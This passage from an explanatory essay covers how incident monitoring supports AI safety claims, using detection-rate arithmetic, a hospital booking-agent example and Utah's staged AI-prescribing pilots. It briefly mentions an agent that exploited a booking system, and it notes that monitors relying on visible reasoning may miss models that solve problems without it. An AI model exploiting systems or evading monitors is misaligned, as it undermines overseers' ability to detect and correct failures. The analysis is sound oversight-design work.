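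| The company could see the use | People run an open-weight model on their own machines | 30% |
| The detector worked | Anthropic's first search of its test records missed a break-in | 90% |
| Staff passed the event on | Meta failed to escalate 11 cases of children's suicidal thoughts | 90% |
| The report was complete | Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian | 95% |
| The company corrected the fault | A developer repairs a booking system but not the agent that exploited it | Not part of d |

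Multiplying the first five shares gives a d of about 22%, so a year without reports is consistent with an average of up to 14 incidents. A perfect detector would lower that limit only to 12, while doubling the share of use that the company can see would lower it to 7. As long as the company sees only 30% of use, d can't exceed 30%, however high the other shares are.

A sceptic should therefore look first for the weakest link, which may not be the one that relies most on technology. The first link is often weak because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature. This is particularly true for models whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect.

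The last link, correction, determines whether finding an incident makes the next one less likely. It doesn't affect whether an absence of reports is good evidence that no incidents occurred. If a company detects and reports every incident but corrects nothing, the regulator has strong evidence that the company is irresponsible.

### Updating a safety argument

A safety argument, often called a safety case, is a document that makes a claim about how safe a system is, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Traditional safety goals can be absolute, such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", an example given by Ziosi and colleagues. When a model can answer the same question in different ways, such certainty about its behaviour is rarely possible, so a claim about how often it fails is easier to test.

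The developer might claim that fewer than one in 100,000 of the hospital booking agent's bookings wrongly cancels another patient's appointment. Before release, its only evidence for this is replays. After release, it can add results from monitoring, which has a d of 0.5 in this example.

| Evidence | Failure rate it supports |
|---|---|
| 3,000 replays, no failures | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 real bookings, no reports | Below 1 in 50,000 |
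| 600,000 real bookings, no reports | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 600,000 real bookings, one report | Below about 1 in 63,000 |

At release, the developer has evidence only for a rate 100 times higher than the one it claims. It should admit this in the argument. Until it has evidence for the claimed rate, it should also limit the agent's use, for example by having hospital staff approve every cancellation.

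The last row shows that one confirmed failure leaves the claim unsupported. The developer should decide in advance what it will do in that case. Fixing the fault doesn't immediately restore support for the claim, because the earlier bookings came from the system as it was before the fix.

The claim can also lose its support without any new failure. If an outside test finds that d is 0.2 instead of 0.5, then 600,000 bookings without a report support only a rate below 1 in 40,000. An argument that relies on monitoring must therefore include the value of d as one of its claims, with the date it was last measured.

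A reader can test a safety argument by looking for a result that would make the developer withdraw it, because an argument the developer would keep regardless of the results offers only reassurance.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. It chooses from preapproved treatments using a questionnaire and photographs of the patient's face. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system offers only treatments for the skin and doesn't cover severe acne.

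Oversight loosens in stages. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each case after the fact up to the 500th, and then check a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes a company post that describes the last stage differently, as a review of a 10% sample each month plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

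If doctors would recognise any serious error, finding none in 100 patients puts the error rate below about 3%, and finding none in 500 puts it below about 0.6%. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly 500 patients beyond the first 100, which would lower the limit to 0.5%.) The table shows how likely doctors would be to find no serious errors at different true error rates.

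| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

Monitoring the first 100 patients would probably reveal a problem if the system makes a serious error with 1 patient in 20, and monitoring the first 500 would probably reveal one if the rate is 1 in 100. Neither sample is large enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. If the service grew to 100,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 600 serious errors.

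Doctors may also miss errors. If they work from the same photographs and questionnaire as the AI, they can't know about anything the patient left out, such as a pregnancy. If they recognised only half of the serious errors, the limits would double to 6% and 1.2%.

The absence of adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because two doctors have to approve each prescription before the patient receives it. The agreement rate is more informative, but it is imprecise. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The state should also read the five disagreements, since one dangerous prescription matters more than five disputes over the strength of a cream. Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so the 95% threshold doesn't require the system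 to improve.

In the third stage, the number of patients can grow while doctors check a smaller share of them. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one contains a serious error that causes no obvious side effect. A 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. For errors like this, d has fallen to about 0.1, and a year without reports would be consistent with an average of up to 30 such errors a year. The sample is much better at catching a sudden deterioration. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one error.

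Utah requires more evidence in a higher-stakes pilot, in which the company Legion uses an AI chatbot to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with the chatbot on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If none of the 1,250 requests led to a serious error, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 0.24%.

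Some terms of Nolla's contract with the state should make a clean record more meaningful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company share data with state-vetted outside auditors. It also bars the company from excluding liability for harm in its terms of service, which gives injured patients a reason to come forward. The company may not imply in its advertising that the state endorses the product, so it can't use the state's permission as reassurance.

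According to KSL, Nolla must send the state monthly reports that include the number of patients and any outcomes observed. The state could then calculate how often those outcomes were observed. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce also asks applicants to plan how they would return to an earlier phase if results got worse.

Patients would need to see some of this evidence to judge the service for themselves. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a *JAMA Health Forum* analysis of an earlier Utah pilot run by the company Doctronic. The analysis found meaningful safeguards but limited pre-launch evidence, and highlighted the need for independent evaluation and public reporting of performance.

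### Where monitoring can't justify confidence

Monitoring gives little direct evidence about rare catastrophes. Even with perfect detection, ten years without a catastrophe are consistent with an average of about one every three years. Showing that the average is below one a century would take about 300 catastrophe-free years.

A developer can instead monitor the safeguards that keep an ordinary failure from becoming a disaster. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if two of the safeguards share a server that is down one time in 1,000, a disaster becomes about ten times more likely. Monitoring can reveal such shared failures long before a disaster, though only along routes to disaster that someone has thought to examine.

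New model versions cause a more routine problem, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. If the booking agent handles 100,000 bookings a month, its developer needs six months without a report to support the claim of 1 in 100,000. If the developer replaces the model every three months, no version runs that long. Some evidence may carry over, such as evidence about the tools' permissions or how reliably staff pass on alerts, but the developer has to explain why it still applies. For a prescribing system like Nolla's, it is sensible to return to reviewing every case after a substantial change of model.

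Evidence also justifies confidence only about the use it covers. A developer that sees 30% of its model's use can make a justified claim about that 30%, but the rest may involve different people with different aims. For slow harms such as isolation, which produce no event for a detector to flag, d is close to zero, and more years without reports don't justify more confidence.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A company whose monitors rely on visible reasoning should therefore measure d again for each new model.
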